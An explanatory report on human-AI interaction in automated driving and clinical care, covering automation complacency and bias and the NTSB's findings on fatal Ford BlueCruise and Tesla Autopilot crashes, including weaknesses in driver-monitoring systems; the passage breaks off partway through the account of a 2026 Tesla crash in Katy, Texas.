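# Human-AI interaction in automated driving and clinical care as a safety problem today

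## How drivers and clinicians work with automation, and how that can fail

*Unpacking Human-AI Interaction in Safety-Critical Industries* (Bach, Kristiansen and colleagues, 2023) defines human-AI interaction as any situation in which a person directly uses an AI system to carry out a task. The paper reviews research on industries where a malfunction can kill or injure people. Driving and medicine are both such industries, and human-AI interaction is now routine in each. Many cars steer and brake themselves on the motorway while the driver watches. Hospitals use software that marks suspicious spots on scans, warns that a patient may be getting worse, or drafts notes. In most of these cases, a person is still the last safeguard and should notice when the machine is wrong and act in time.

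Psychologists worried about that arrangement in chemical plants and cockpits decades before it reached family cars. Their early work explains much of what goes wrong on roads and in clinics today.

### What the driver must do at each level

Engineers and regulators sort driving automation into six levels by how much of the driving remains with the human. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, defines the levels in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*; the current edition is from 2021.

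| Level | What the system does | What the human must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or steps in for a moment (emergency braking, blind-spot warning) | Drive |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both at once | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2, partial automation | Steers and controls speed together | Watch the road throughout, respond to hazards, take over at once if the system fails |
| 3, conditional automation | Does all the driving under set conditions | Take over when the system requests it; looking away is allowed until then |
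| 4, driverless operation | Does all the driving within a defined area or set of conditions | Nothing, while the car stays within those limits |
| 5 | Does all the driving everywhere | Nothing |

The most important division for safety is between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 car keeps its lane and its distance from the vehicle ahead, which feels a lot like being driven. But under the SAE definitions reprinted in PARTS's *Market Penetration of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS)* (2024), the driver is still responsible for all "object and event detection and response", such as seeing a stopped lorry and avoiding it. This is true even of the hands-free versions that the industry markets as "Level 2+".

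Level 3 systems, which are very rare, let the driver look away, and the manufacturer takes on legal responsibility while the system is active. According to the International Energy Agency's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026), Mercedes-Benz sold the first such system from 2021. It worked in dense motorway traffic and good weather at up to 95 km/h, and gave the driver ten seconds' warning before a takeover, when control passes from the automation to the driver. Mercedes dropped it from its latest model update in early 2026 in favour of Level 2+, and BMW reportedly plans a similar move. China, by contrast, granted its first local permits for two Level 3 models in 2025. Level 4 systems, which do not hand control to a person in the car, exist mainly as robotaxis, with about 8,000 in some 20 cities in 2025.

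Partial automation, by contrast, has become common in new cars within a decade. The IEA estimates that around half of the new cars sold worldwide in 2025 had Level 2 automation, up from less than 1% ten years earlier. The market analyst Berg Insight, whose figures Computer Weekly published, gives 35.6% for the same year. The two presumably define Level 2 differently, so the evidence supports only a rough range of between a third and a half.

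Chinese figures need particular care because sources seem to use "Level 2+" differently. The IEA counts Level 2+ in 10% of the cars sold in China in 2025 (and 6% in the United States). ChinaEVHome's *L2+ ADAS in 87.4% of China's New Energy Passenger Cars in Jan-April* (2026) reports the China Passenger Car Association's figure, which covers only new-energy cars (mostly battery-electric cars and plug-in hybrids). That narrower base and a few months of growth are unlikely to explain the gap. The association is probably counting every car at Level 2 or above, which would fit the 78% that Yicai's *Half of New Cars Sold in China Have L2 Assisted Driving Tech* gave for "L2 or higher" in new-energy cars a year earlier. In the United States, PARTS, a data-sharing partnership of carmakers and the federal road safety regulator, found Level 2 in 33.8% of model-year 2023 vehicles from nine makers, up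 from 1.2% for model year 2017. All these figures count cars that have the feature and don't measure how much people drive with it switched on.

### Kinds of clinical AI and who uses them

Most clinical AI that bears on diagnosis or treatment is clinical decision support, meaning software that gives a clinician a finding, risk score, warning or recommendation about a patient. Image-reading software marks or scores suspicious areas on a mammogram, an X-ray or the live video of a colonoscopy. The clinician decides whether each finding is real and keeps looking for anything the software missed. Risk-alert software runs in the background, using the patient's electronic record to score the risk of a condition such as sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It sends a warning when the score crosses a threshold. Clinicians can also describe a case to a diagnostic chatbot, which usually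 replies with a list of possible diagnoses and some reasoning.

Drafting tools turn a recorded consultation into a clinical note or propose a reply to a patient's message, and the clinician corrects the text and signs it. Any error the clinician misses enters the record, where the next doctor may act on it.

The American Medical Association surveyed 1,692 US physicians in January and February 2026 for AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). Of those who answered the question about use, 72% had brought at least one AI tool into their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. A more widely quoted figure comes from the association's press release, *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), which states that 81% of physicians use AI. In the survey's detailed results, 81% is the share with "any awareness or use", and the additional nine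 percentage points are doctors who were unsure which AI tools their practice offered. The 2023 survey did not offer that answer, so 72% is the fairer comparison with 2023's 38%.

Much of this use is reading and paperwork. Summaries of research and standards of care were the most common use (39%), followed by discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes (30%), visit notes and billing codes (28%), and chart summaries (28%). About 19% of doctors had AI draft replies to patients. Only 17% reported using it to help with diagnosis, up from 12% in 2024. These figures are self-reported, and a physician who receives a risk alert from the hospital's record system may not count that as using AI.

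### Watching, taking over and checking

Automation leaves people with three jobs: watching a system that usually works, taking over when it fails or reaches its limits, and checking its advice before acting on it. Level 2 drivers have to watch and take over, Level 3 drivers only have to take over, and clinicians mostly check advice.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of why working with automation is hard. It is mainly about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge observed that a designer who considers the operator unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves the operator the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. These tasks are an arbitrary collection, often assigned with little thought about how a person will manage them.

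Monitoring automation is hard because people's attention lapses. Bainbridge cited laboratory vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little was happening. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Plant managers tried to keep operators attentive by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge noted that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Requiring drivers to keep a hand on the wheel has the same weakness, since they can hold it while looking elsewhere.

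Taking over from automation requires skill and an up-to-date understanding of the situation, and automation erodes both. Physical skills, especially fine timing, decay without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months monitoring may have become an inexperienced one. Understanding the situation also takes time. Bainbridge noted that operators running a plant by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, whereas a Mercedes driver using Level 3 automation got ten seconds to take over. A takeover almost always means that something has gone wrong and probably calls for unusual actions, so the person needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

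Bainbridge's most pessimistic argument is about checking. The owners installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account, so a person cannot verify its decisions as they come, only judge whether they look acceptable. If human judgement was inadequate in the first place, the person has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them. "The human monitor has been given an impossible task," she wrote. That may be too pessimistic for some clinical work. A radiologist can examine the same image as the software, but a doctor who receives a risk score computed from dozens of variables is much closer to the position Bainbridge described. Checking also adds work. She cited a study in which performance fell with computer help because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

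She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the largest investment in training that person. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault can no longer be controlled. She advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

Bainbridge reasoned mostly from other people's studies and from practice. Ten years later, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) directly tested how well people monitor automation. Forty people completed four 30-minute sessions of a flight simulation on a personal computer. They did the tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine checked for system malfunctions, and they were supposed to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's detection rate stayed constant, either high or low. For others,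 it switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant rate were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than people with the changing rate.

The same researchers also ran a version with no other tasks, and there people detected failures very efficiently whatever the pattern of reliability. So the earlier lapses happened because people gave their attention to the tasks that seemed to need it, not simply because they were bored. A doctor with a full waiting room or a driver using a phone also has competing tasks, the condition in which detection got worse. These results don't establish that an undistracted driver is safe. The sessions lasted half an hour, which barely reaches the point at which vigilance usually fades. An experiment also has to produce failures often enough to count them, while a car may go months between serious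 failures.

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the later research and found that both novices and experts became complacent, and that simple practice did not overcome this.

### Names for the failures

*Automation complacency* means monitoring a system less closely because it usually works. After a hundred uneventful trips, for example, a driver starts answering messages while the car steers. Investigators found that drivers had relied too much on the automation in two fatal crashes of Ford cars in 2024.

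*Automation bias* means giving automated advice more weight than it deserves, and it leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice. For example, a radiologist recalls a healthy woman for further tests because the software marked a harmless spot, the kind of mistake that one mammogram experiment was designed to provoke. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem that the system did not flag, as when a doctor does not consider sepsis in a feverish patient because no alert has appeared. Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias, and that it affects teams as well as individuals. They treat automation bias and complacency as overlapping, with attention central to both. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice, because a person who has stopped looking will also miss problems the system did not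 flag.

*Mode confusion* occurs when a person is mistaken about which mode the system is in, and therefore about who is doing what. Ford's BlueCruise, a Level 2 system, makes this mistake easy. As the US National Transportation Safety Board describes in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), the system switches from a hands-free mode to a hands-required mode when the driver accelerates above 80 mph. The dashboard icon changes, but a driver who overlooks it may keep both hands in his lap. The first warning to put his hands on the wheel comes after 15 seconds, in which a car at 80 mph travels a third of a mile.

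*Overreliance* is depending on a system when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is ignoring it when it is right. A nurse who dismisses a correct sepsis alert because the last ten were false is underrelying. Her reaction is understandable, because even a fairly accurate detector can produce mostly false alerts when the condition is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 patients have a condition, and that an alert catches 9 of them but also fires for 10% of the other 990. Staff then receive 108 alerts, of which 99 are false.

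*Calibrated trust* is reliance that rises and falls with how reliable the system is on the task at hand. For example, a driver lets the car steer on a clear motorway but takes the wheel back before roadworks.

The decay of skill that Bainbridge described is now called *deskilling*. For example, an endoscopist who has worked with AI for months finds fewer growths when the software is down. In the AMA survey, more doctors were clearly concerned about loss of skills among today's students and residents (70%) than about losing their own (28%).

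### How to measure a person and an AI together

Whether the person and the AI do well together depends on two abilities that a single accuracy figure blends: accepting the AI's output when it is right, and rejecting it when it is wrong. A short formula separates them:

T = a·r + (1 − a)·c

Here T is team accuracy, the share of cases in which the final decision is right, and *a* is the share in which the AI is right. When the AI is right, the final decision is right with frequency *r*. When the AI is wrong, the final decision is still right with frequency *c*, so *c* measures how well the person catches the AI's errors.

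Take invented values: a = 0.90, r = 0.95 and c = 0.25. Then T = 0.855 + 0.025 = 0.88. Suppose further that the same person working alone would be right in 80% of cases. Over 1,000 imaginary cases it might look like this:

| | Cases | Person alone right | Person with AI right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 900 | 740 | 855 |
| AI wrong | 100 | 60 | 25 |
| All | 1,000 | 800 | 880 |

The person made 80 more correct decisions with the AI than without it, but was a poor safeguard against its errors, letting 75 of 100 through. The bottom row shows that on those 100 cases, the person was right only 25 times with the AI and would have been right 60 times without it. Reporting only the average result of a trial hides this loss. To detect automation bias, researchers have to compare people's decisions with and without the AI on the cases where it errs.

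The team is also less accurate than the AI alone, which scores 0.90. The person corrected 25 of the AI's errors but overrode 45 of its correct outputs. For the team to beat the AI, the person must correct more errors than they introduce, or (1 − a)·c > a·(1 − r). With these values, *c* would have to exceed 0.45. This is harder when the AI is more accurate. At a = 0.99, there are only 10 errors per 1,000 cases to correct, while a person who still overrides 5% of correct outputs introduces about 50. That person would raise the team's accuracy by always deferring to the AI, but then r = 1 and c = 0, so team accuracy equals *a* and the person no longer catches any of the AI's errors.

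The formula counts a missed cancer and a needless recall as one error each, though no patient would consider them equal. For driving, a response must also be in time to count as right, and the average is very little use, because in any given second on a motorway *a* is so close to 1 that T looks excellent whatever the driver does. The quantity that matters for driving is *c*, which is hard to measure because ordinary use produces few errors to catch. Experimenters therefore often plant wrong advice, and much of the evidence from the road comes from crashes.

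## Two fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes and the limits of driver monitoring

On 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E ran into a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, and killed the Honda's driver. Eight days later, another Mach-E hit two stationary cars on a motorway in Philadelphia and killed both their drivers. BlueCruise was steering and controlling speed in both Fords. Neither Ford driver braked or swerved, and neither car did so by itself. The NTSB, which investigates transport accidents but has no power to make rules, reported on the two crashes together in March 2026.

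In both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, a camera pointed at the driver's face recorded the driver as attentive right up to the impact. A camera that follows the eyes should measure attention better than the system in the Teslas involved in the Level 2 crashes the agency had investigated before. Those cars inferred attention from the force of the driver's hands on the wheel, which is a crude measure. Before a fatal crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, Tesla's Autopilot was on for 37 minutes and registered the driver's hands for 25 seconds in total.

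### What BlueCruise leaves to the driver

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and slows for the vehicle ahead, with software that keeps the car centred in its lane. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel only on motorways that Ford has approved and for which the car has detailed maps. The car also has automatic emergency braking, a separate system that brakes hard when a collision looks imminent.

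At motorway speed, a driver cannot count on either the cruise control or the emergency braking to stop for a stationary car. The NTSB explains that above 65 mph, the cruise control does not respond to any vehicle that its sensors have never registered as moving. Ford told investigators that it chose this deliberately, because at long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped vehicle, and sudden braking for no reason affects the traffic around the car. Emergency braking has no such cut-off, but it activates only when the camera and radar together identify a hazard with high confidence. Ford said it would not expect current systems of this type to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at high speed in the dark.

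The owner's manual warns that the car may fail to detect vehicles without tail lights at night, but it does not mention that above 65 mph the cruise control ignores stationary vehicles. The speed limit on the San Antonio motorway was 70 mph, so a driver could obey it and still be the only dependable safeguard against hitting a stopped car.

Safety tests of the time could not have exposed this gap, because testers drove too slowly. The two American programmes tested emergency braking against a stopped car at up to 25 mph, and the European one at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all of them. A much tougher federal standard, which applies to most new cars from September 2029, requires them to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph, including at night. Between 62 and 90 mph the brakes must come on, but the standard does not specify how much they must slow the car.

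Even late braking would greatly reduce the risk of serious or fatal injury. The NTSB calculates that a car travelling at 74 mph that began braking hard 146 feet from an obstacle would hit it at about 39 mph. In the crash data the agency cites, the chance of a serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at 74 mph and under 1% at 39 mph.

### San Antonio: a driver following the navigation screen

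The San Antonio driver was 44, had bought his Ford new and had driven it nearly 12,000 miles. Police found no signs that he was intoxicated. Shortly before 10 p.m. he was driving home to Houston, following directions on the car's central screen to a charging station. The Honda was stopped in the centre lane. Investigators could not determine why, but its driver's blood alcohol was roughly four times the level at which Texas presumes impairment, which may have been a factor.

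An attentive driver would have had a good chance of avoiding the Honda. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda was in view for 1,300 feet, about 12 seconds at the Ford's speed. At least some of its rear lights were probably on. A woman driving ahead of the Ford, in a car without cruise control, came upon the Honda and changed lanes in time. The Ford hit the Honda at 74.7 mph. The Ford's driver told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

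The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, most likely by the navigation display, due to his overreliance on BlueCruise. It lists the Honda's position in a traffic lane and the Ford's inability to detect the Honda as contributing factors. The Ford recorded where the driver was looking, which is strong evidence that he was distracted. The evidence that BlueCruise led him to look away is more circumstantial, since people also stare at navigation screens when they steer the car themselves.

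### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed and a phone

More went wrong in the Philadelphia crash, which happened at 3:16 a.m. The NTSB estimates that the 23-year-old Ford driver's blood alcohol was between 0.14 and 0.19 g/dL, about twice the 0.08 at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. Her blood also contained THC, the main psychoactive substance in cannabis, though the level does not show how recently she had used it. She was driving at 72.4 mph through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. She told police that her car had been in "auto drive", doing no more than 64 mph. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had pulled up behind it to help. The Prius driver was standing on the road, and the Elantra driver was getting out.

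Her speed left much less time to react. Given the shape of the road, the Elantra was in view for at least 524 feet, which is 5 seconds at 71 mph but almost 8 seconds at 45. She may have had even less time, because the car in front of her hid the obstruction until that car swerved, and investigators could not tell exactly when it did. At 45 mph, the Ford would also have been within the speed range in which emergency braking had worked in tests.

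The Ford was traveling at 72 mph, and its emergency braking did not activate. Its sensors tracked the swerving car until 1.8 seconds before impact, then registered nothing ahead for more than a second. They detected the stationary Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, from 49 feet away. The software assigned that detection a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5, and emergency braking requires a 5. It requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late for any driver to react.

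Ford sells a version of cruise control that reads speed-limit signs and adjusts to them, which could have limited her speed. BlueCruise works without it, and the feature was evidently off. Even if it had been on, she could have driven at 65 mph in the work zone, because drivers can set it to run up to 20 mph over the limit. The NTSB lists this weak connection between speed control and BlueCruise as a contributing cause, along with her speeding. It gives the probable cause as her impairment by alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, together with distraction, likely by a phone, and overreliance on BlueCruise.

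A drunk driver going 27 mph over the limit might well have hit the Elantra in a car with no automation. About three in ten US road deaths occur in crashes that involve an alcohol-impaired driver. The Philadelphia crash is therefore weak evidence that partial automation causes crashes, but it is better evidence about the driver monitor, which does not check for impairment or drowsiness. Ford has a separate drowsiness feature, but it measures how unevenly the driver steers, so it can't operate while BlueCruise is steering.

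### How the camera classes a driver as attentive

Ford's driver monitoring system works in five steps:

1. A camera on top of the steering column films the driver's face, and software estimates the direction of the gaze from the eyes and head.
2. The software assigns that direction to a zone, such as the windscreen, the instrument panel, the central console, a side window or the footwell. Only the windscreen counts as attentive.
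3. When the gaze leaves the windscreen, a timer starts. After 5 continuous seconds the car shows a warning and sounds a chime. A driver who is looking at the instrument panel gets only the visual warning, and the chime follows 3 seconds later.
4. If the driver still does not look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a warning that the driver can feel. Eventually it brakes to about 6 mph, or to a standstill if it cannot see the lane markings.
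5. As soon as the gaze returns to the windscreen, the timer goes back to zero. A look of 0.2 seconds is normally enough.

The reset made the rest of the procedure useless in the San Antonio crash. The car recorded the driver's gaze five times a second for the last 5 seconds before impact, so a 0.2-second look is a single reading. The table ends at impact, when the car was traveling at 74.7 mph, or about 110 feet per second. The timer column starts from zero when the recording begins.

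| Seconds before impact | Looking at | Duration | Distance travelled | Ford's timer at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Console | 1.4 s | 153 ft | 1.4 s |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft | 0 |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Console | 1.6 s | 175 ft | 1.6 s |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 s | 44 ft | 0 |
| 1.2 to 0.2 | Console | 1.0 s | 110 ft | 1.0 s |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 s | 22 ft | 0 |

The driver spent 4 of the 5 seconds looking at the console, and in that time the car covered nearly 440 feet. The timer never came close to 5 seconds, and the car gave no warning and classed him as attentive with medium to high confidence. Each look was also shorter than the 2-second maximum that NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, recommends for a glance at an in-car screen, and a limit on single glances cannot catch a driver who looks away repeatedly.

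His looks at the road were probably too short to be useful. The NTSB cites a laboratory study by Wolfe and colleagues (2019) in which people spotted sudden, obvious hazards in film clips lasting between a quarter and half a second. But half of the clips contained a hazard, so participants expected them. When Kosovicheva and colleagues (2022) put hazards in only 1% of clips, participants missed 57% of the hazards. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect a stopped car. A stopped car is also hard to recognise as stationary from behind, because the main clue is that its image grows, which takes time to notice.

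Drivers also respond more slowly to hazards after looking away from the road. Horrey and Wickens (2007) had people drive a simulator by hand and presented a hazard about 2.5 seconds away just after they looked up from a display. Those who had looked down for less than 1.1 seconds responded in 1.5 seconds on average and never crashed. After glances longer than 1.6 seconds, drivers took 2 seconds on average to respond and crashed more often.

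### Would a stricter rule have caught him?

Ford's driver monitor warned the San Antonio driver twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before impact. Each warning came after the driver had looked away continuously for at least 5 seconds, and possibly 8, because the data do not show whether a silent warning came first.

The warning at 8 seconds came early enough for the driver to stop, since the Ford was still almost 880 feet from the Honda. If he had taken 2 seconds to react and then braked as hard as the NTSB considers achievable on a dry road, he would have needed about 430 feet. He evidently looked up, because the warning ended. By the time he looked back at the console, the monitor had already restarted its count from zero.

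The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) requires a stricter monitor for its top safety ratings. The car must warn the driver after 3 continuous seconds of looking away from the road. It must also warn when looks away add up to 10 seconds within any 30-second period, and only a 2-second look at the road resets that total.

With the 3-second limit, the last warning would have come at least 2 seconds sooner, 10 seconds or more before impact. The limit would not have triggered a warning in the final 5 seconds, when the longest look at the console lasted 1.6 seconds.

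The cumulative limit is meant to catch repeated short looks away. The NTSB estimates that the driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, above the limit of 10. This estimate is somewhat too high because it includes the entire look that led to the warning at 29 seconds, and most of that look came before the 30-second period. Within the period, the driver looked away for a minimum of 10 to 13 seconds, which still reaches the limit.

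Whether the warning would have sounded in time depends on whether the driver looked at the road long enough to reset the count. If he never did so for 2 seconds at a stretch between the two warnings, his total would have reached 10 seconds at least 8 seconds before impact. But 13 to 16 seconds passed between the first warning and the start of his next long look away, and he may well have watched the road for 2 consecutive seconds in that time. The count would then have restarted, and he might have reached the limit only in the last few seconds or not at all. Euro NCAP's rules would have warned him sooner and perhaps more often, but nobody can show that they would have saved the Honda's driver. Their main advantage in this case is that a brief glance at the road would not have reset the count.

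### The phone that counted as the road

No timer would have helped in the Philadelphia crash, because for the last 5 seconds the monitor recorded the driver's gaze as on the windscreen, with high confidence. She had received one warning, 26 seconds before the crash. The only image the camera saved, taken 2 seconds before impact, shows her sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark object with a straight edge and rounded corners in her left hand.

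Investigators suspected that she was looking at a phone on top of the steering wheel, and in November 2024 they went to a Ford facility to test how the driver monitor would classify that. They sat a man in a parked 2022 Mach-E and matched his position to the saved image. He looked in turn at markers on the windscreen, markers just below it and a phone he held on top of the wheel, while investigators read the software's classification of each look.

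The monitor classified looks at the phone as "Front Windshield" whether he held it upright or sideways. It was much more accurate with the markers. It classified looks at the windscreen as the windscreen and looks just below it as the instrument panel, with one mixed result when the sideways phone forced him to move his head. With no phone in the way, it classified even looks at a marker on top of the steering wheel as the instrument panel.

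A phone on top of the steering wheel is in the driver's line of sight to the road, so the driver's eyes point in the same direction whether they are focused on the phone or on the traffic. The camera sits lower and faces the driver, so it can measure where the eyes point but cannot detect whether a phone is in the way.

The test involved one person in a stationary car, and he was 3 inches taller than the Philadelphia driver. It shows that the monitor could miss a phone in that position, but not whether she was reading one. Her phone records show no call or text at the moment of the crash, and investigators never got access to the phone to check for use of other apps. The NTSB accordingly says only that the monitor "would have permitted" her to use the phone without a warning.

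Even a perfect gaze tracker would miss some drivers who will fail to respond to a hazard. Victor and colleagues (2018), whose work the NTSB also cites, found that drivers can have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on a hazard and still not act, because they expect the car to deal with it. A camera would class such a driver as attentive because their eyes are on the hazard.

### What drivers do when the car steers

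The San Antonio crash left open whether automation makes drivers look away, but several on-road studies that the NTSB reviews suggest that it does. In four-week field trials, Reagan and colleagues (2021 and 2025) found that drivers handled phones and in-car screens more with Level 2 automation on than when driving manually. Gaspar and Carney (2019) and Morando and colleagues (2021) found that drivers using automation looked away from the road for longer at a time, both on average and at the extreme.

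Such comparisons have a weakness, because drivers choose when to switch the system on. In interviews with Tesla drivers, Lin and colleagues (2018) found that people disengage in situations they consider less risky. Some of the difference may therefore come from easy roads rather than the automation. Even so, the San Antonio crash happened on an easy road that was straight, lit and nearly empty.

Better automation can make the problem worse. In the 2025 trials, drivers multitasked considerably more with a newer system that steered for longer without interruption than with an older one from the same manufacturer. This fits Bainbridge's warning that the most reliable systems put the greatest demands on the person who supervises them.

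Many owners also think that looking away is safe. Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli (2024) surveyed people who regularly used Level 2 systems from three manufacturers. All three groups said they were more likely to do other things while driving with the system on, and that doing so was safer than with it off. The share who were comfortable treating the car as fully self-driving ranged from 12% to 52% across manufacturers, so the design or the marketing seems to matter a lot.

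Warnings do not quickly correct inattention. Mueller and colleagues (2025) followed drivers whose systems required a hand on the wheel and found that the drivers set off the first-stage warning every 3.2 miles on average, or about once every three minutes at 65 mph. When warnings are that frequent, drivers can easily start responding by touching the wheel without paying any more attention to the road.

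The NTSB bases its case for a better monitor on the two crash records and on what European testers already require. It does not cite a trial in which stricter warnings, or locking inattentive drivers out of the system, reduced crashes. It does cite evidence for a different approach, giving the driver something to do. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) report that drivers stay more engaged when the car lets them share the steering, even though it then holds the middle of the lane less precisely. Drivers can feel that the steering is imperfect, so they are less inclined to leave it to the car. This works only with hands on the wheel, so it is of no use in a system sold for hands-free driving.

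### Ratings and rules

In the United States, pressure to improve driver monitoring has come mainly from private testers. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body, began rating the safeguards of Level 2 systems in 2024. Its testers check how accurately a car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-shaped object in the driver's hand, and whether a weight on the steering wheel can fool it. In the first round, IIHS rated 11 of 14 systems "poor", the lowest grade, including BlueCruise on the Mach-E. The NTSB nevertheless writes that both IIHS and the magazine Consumer Reports rated BlueCruise favourably compared with other makers' systems. The two testers have disagreed about some of the same cars, which suggests there is no settled view yet of what a good safeguard is.

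European governments have gone further and made driver monitoring compulsory. The European Union has required a distraction warning that tracks the driver's gaze in new models since 2024 and in every new car since July 2026. The rule applies in manual driving as well as when a Level 2 system is on. UN Regulation 171, in force since September 2024, also makes driver monitoring a condition for approving Level 2 systems in the countries that apply it, which do not include the United States.

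NHTSA has no equivalent standard. The NTSB asked it in 2020 to develop one with SAE International, which showed no interest. NHTSA told investigators in 2025 that it had the expertise to do the work alone, and it presented some first research results that November. It also missed Congress's November 2024 deadline for a rule requiring technology that detects impaired drivers in all new cars. It was still planning to spend until November 2026 analysing the comments on its first consultation.

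### What the NTSB asked for and what has happened since

The NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to build a monitor that adds up short distractions over time, can tell a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and times its warnings to minimize how long drivers look away from the road. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because drivers can currently switch it off, and to set tighter limits on speeding. It asked NHTSA to require the same kind of monitor in every new car with Level 2 automation. It asked the Department of Transportation, NHTSA's parent agency, to write design guidelines for these systems, including maximum speeds that match what the sensors can handle; BlueCruise's hands-on mode works at up to 113 mph.

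The agency's other two recommendations are that new cars record what the automation was doing and automatically notify the manufacturer of serious crashes. Police could not have established that BlueCruise was on in either crash without Ford's help, because no federal rule requires cars to record it. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Until cars record and report this data, official counts of Level 2 crashes will miss an unknown number.

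NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy put the responsibility on manufacturers and federal regulators. "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," she said in the agency's press release (NTSB, 2026). That emphasis seems right because the manual already contained instructions for both drivers to keep their eyes on the road, and the San Antonio driver knew the system well.

Ford and NHTSA do not have to follow the recommendations. Those addressed to Ford cover only new vehicles, so full compliance would not by itself change the cars already on the road. The cars in the two crashes ran BlueCruise 1.0, and Ford has since moved to version 1.4, so the findings may not all apply to its newest models. Use of the system has grown. According to Dnistran's *Ford's BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*, drivers passed one billion hands-free miles in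 autumn 2026, and Ford now allows hands-free driving with a trailer on its 2027 F-150 pickup.

NHTSA opened its own defect investigation of BlueCruise in April 2024 and moved it to a more detailed stage in January 2025. In September 2026 it opened another into openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their cars themselves. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that the five crashes, all into stopped vehicles, also injured 11 people.

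## Two fatal Tesla crashes in which the driver pressed the accelerator

Both Ford drivers left speed and steering to BlueCruise until impact. In a car with partial automation, a driver can also override only the speed control by pressing the accelerator, as with ordinary cruise control, and the software may keep steering. Two Tesla drivers had the automation on and overrode its speed control before they crashed, one in Key Largo, Florida, in 2019 and the other in Katy, Texas, in June 2026. Both cars continued straight where the road ended at a T-junction, and each crash killed a bystander.

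A Miami jury held Tesla partly responsible for the Key Largo crash, and the company is appealing the $243 million judgment. The Katy driver faces a manslaughter charge.

### Key Largo: 62 mph with the car still steering

On 25 April 2019, a man was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a two-lane rural road with almost no lighting. He was using Autopilot, which combines adaptive cruise control with a lane-centring feature called Autosteer. Off highways, the cruise control would not exceed 45 mph. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), a pre-trial ruling, he pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 mph while the car continued to steer. He then dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people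 standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died, and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

The driver told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone. Oh my God." The junction had been in clear view for at least 1,000 feet, or 11 seconds at his speed, and he accepted that he could have prevented the crash.

Before impact, the car had also detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe. It sounded no warning and did not brake, although its collision warning and emergency braking can both work at up to 90 mph.

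Tesla had evidence that this driver supervised Autopilot poorly. In three months he had received 23 "strikeouts", in which Autopilot shuts off because the driver has ignored its warnings. He got around them by pulling over, shifting into park and back into drive, and turning Autopilot on again. On the day of the crash he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from the next. Ford's safeguard was also easy to reset, because its timer went back to zero after a glance at the road.

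The driver testified that he knew Autopilot did not make the car self-driving and that stopping at signs was his job, but he also thought the car would stop for a parked vehicle. A driver can know who is responsible and still be wrong about what the car will do, and most of the warnings on the screen and in the manual address responsibility.

### Katy: the pedal at 100%

At about 8 p.m. on 19 June 2026, in daylight and on a dry road, a 2025 Model 3 left a residential street in Katy, near Houston, and went through the brick wall of a house, killing a 76-year-old woman in the front room. The 44-year-old driver, who was alone in the car, had minor injuries.

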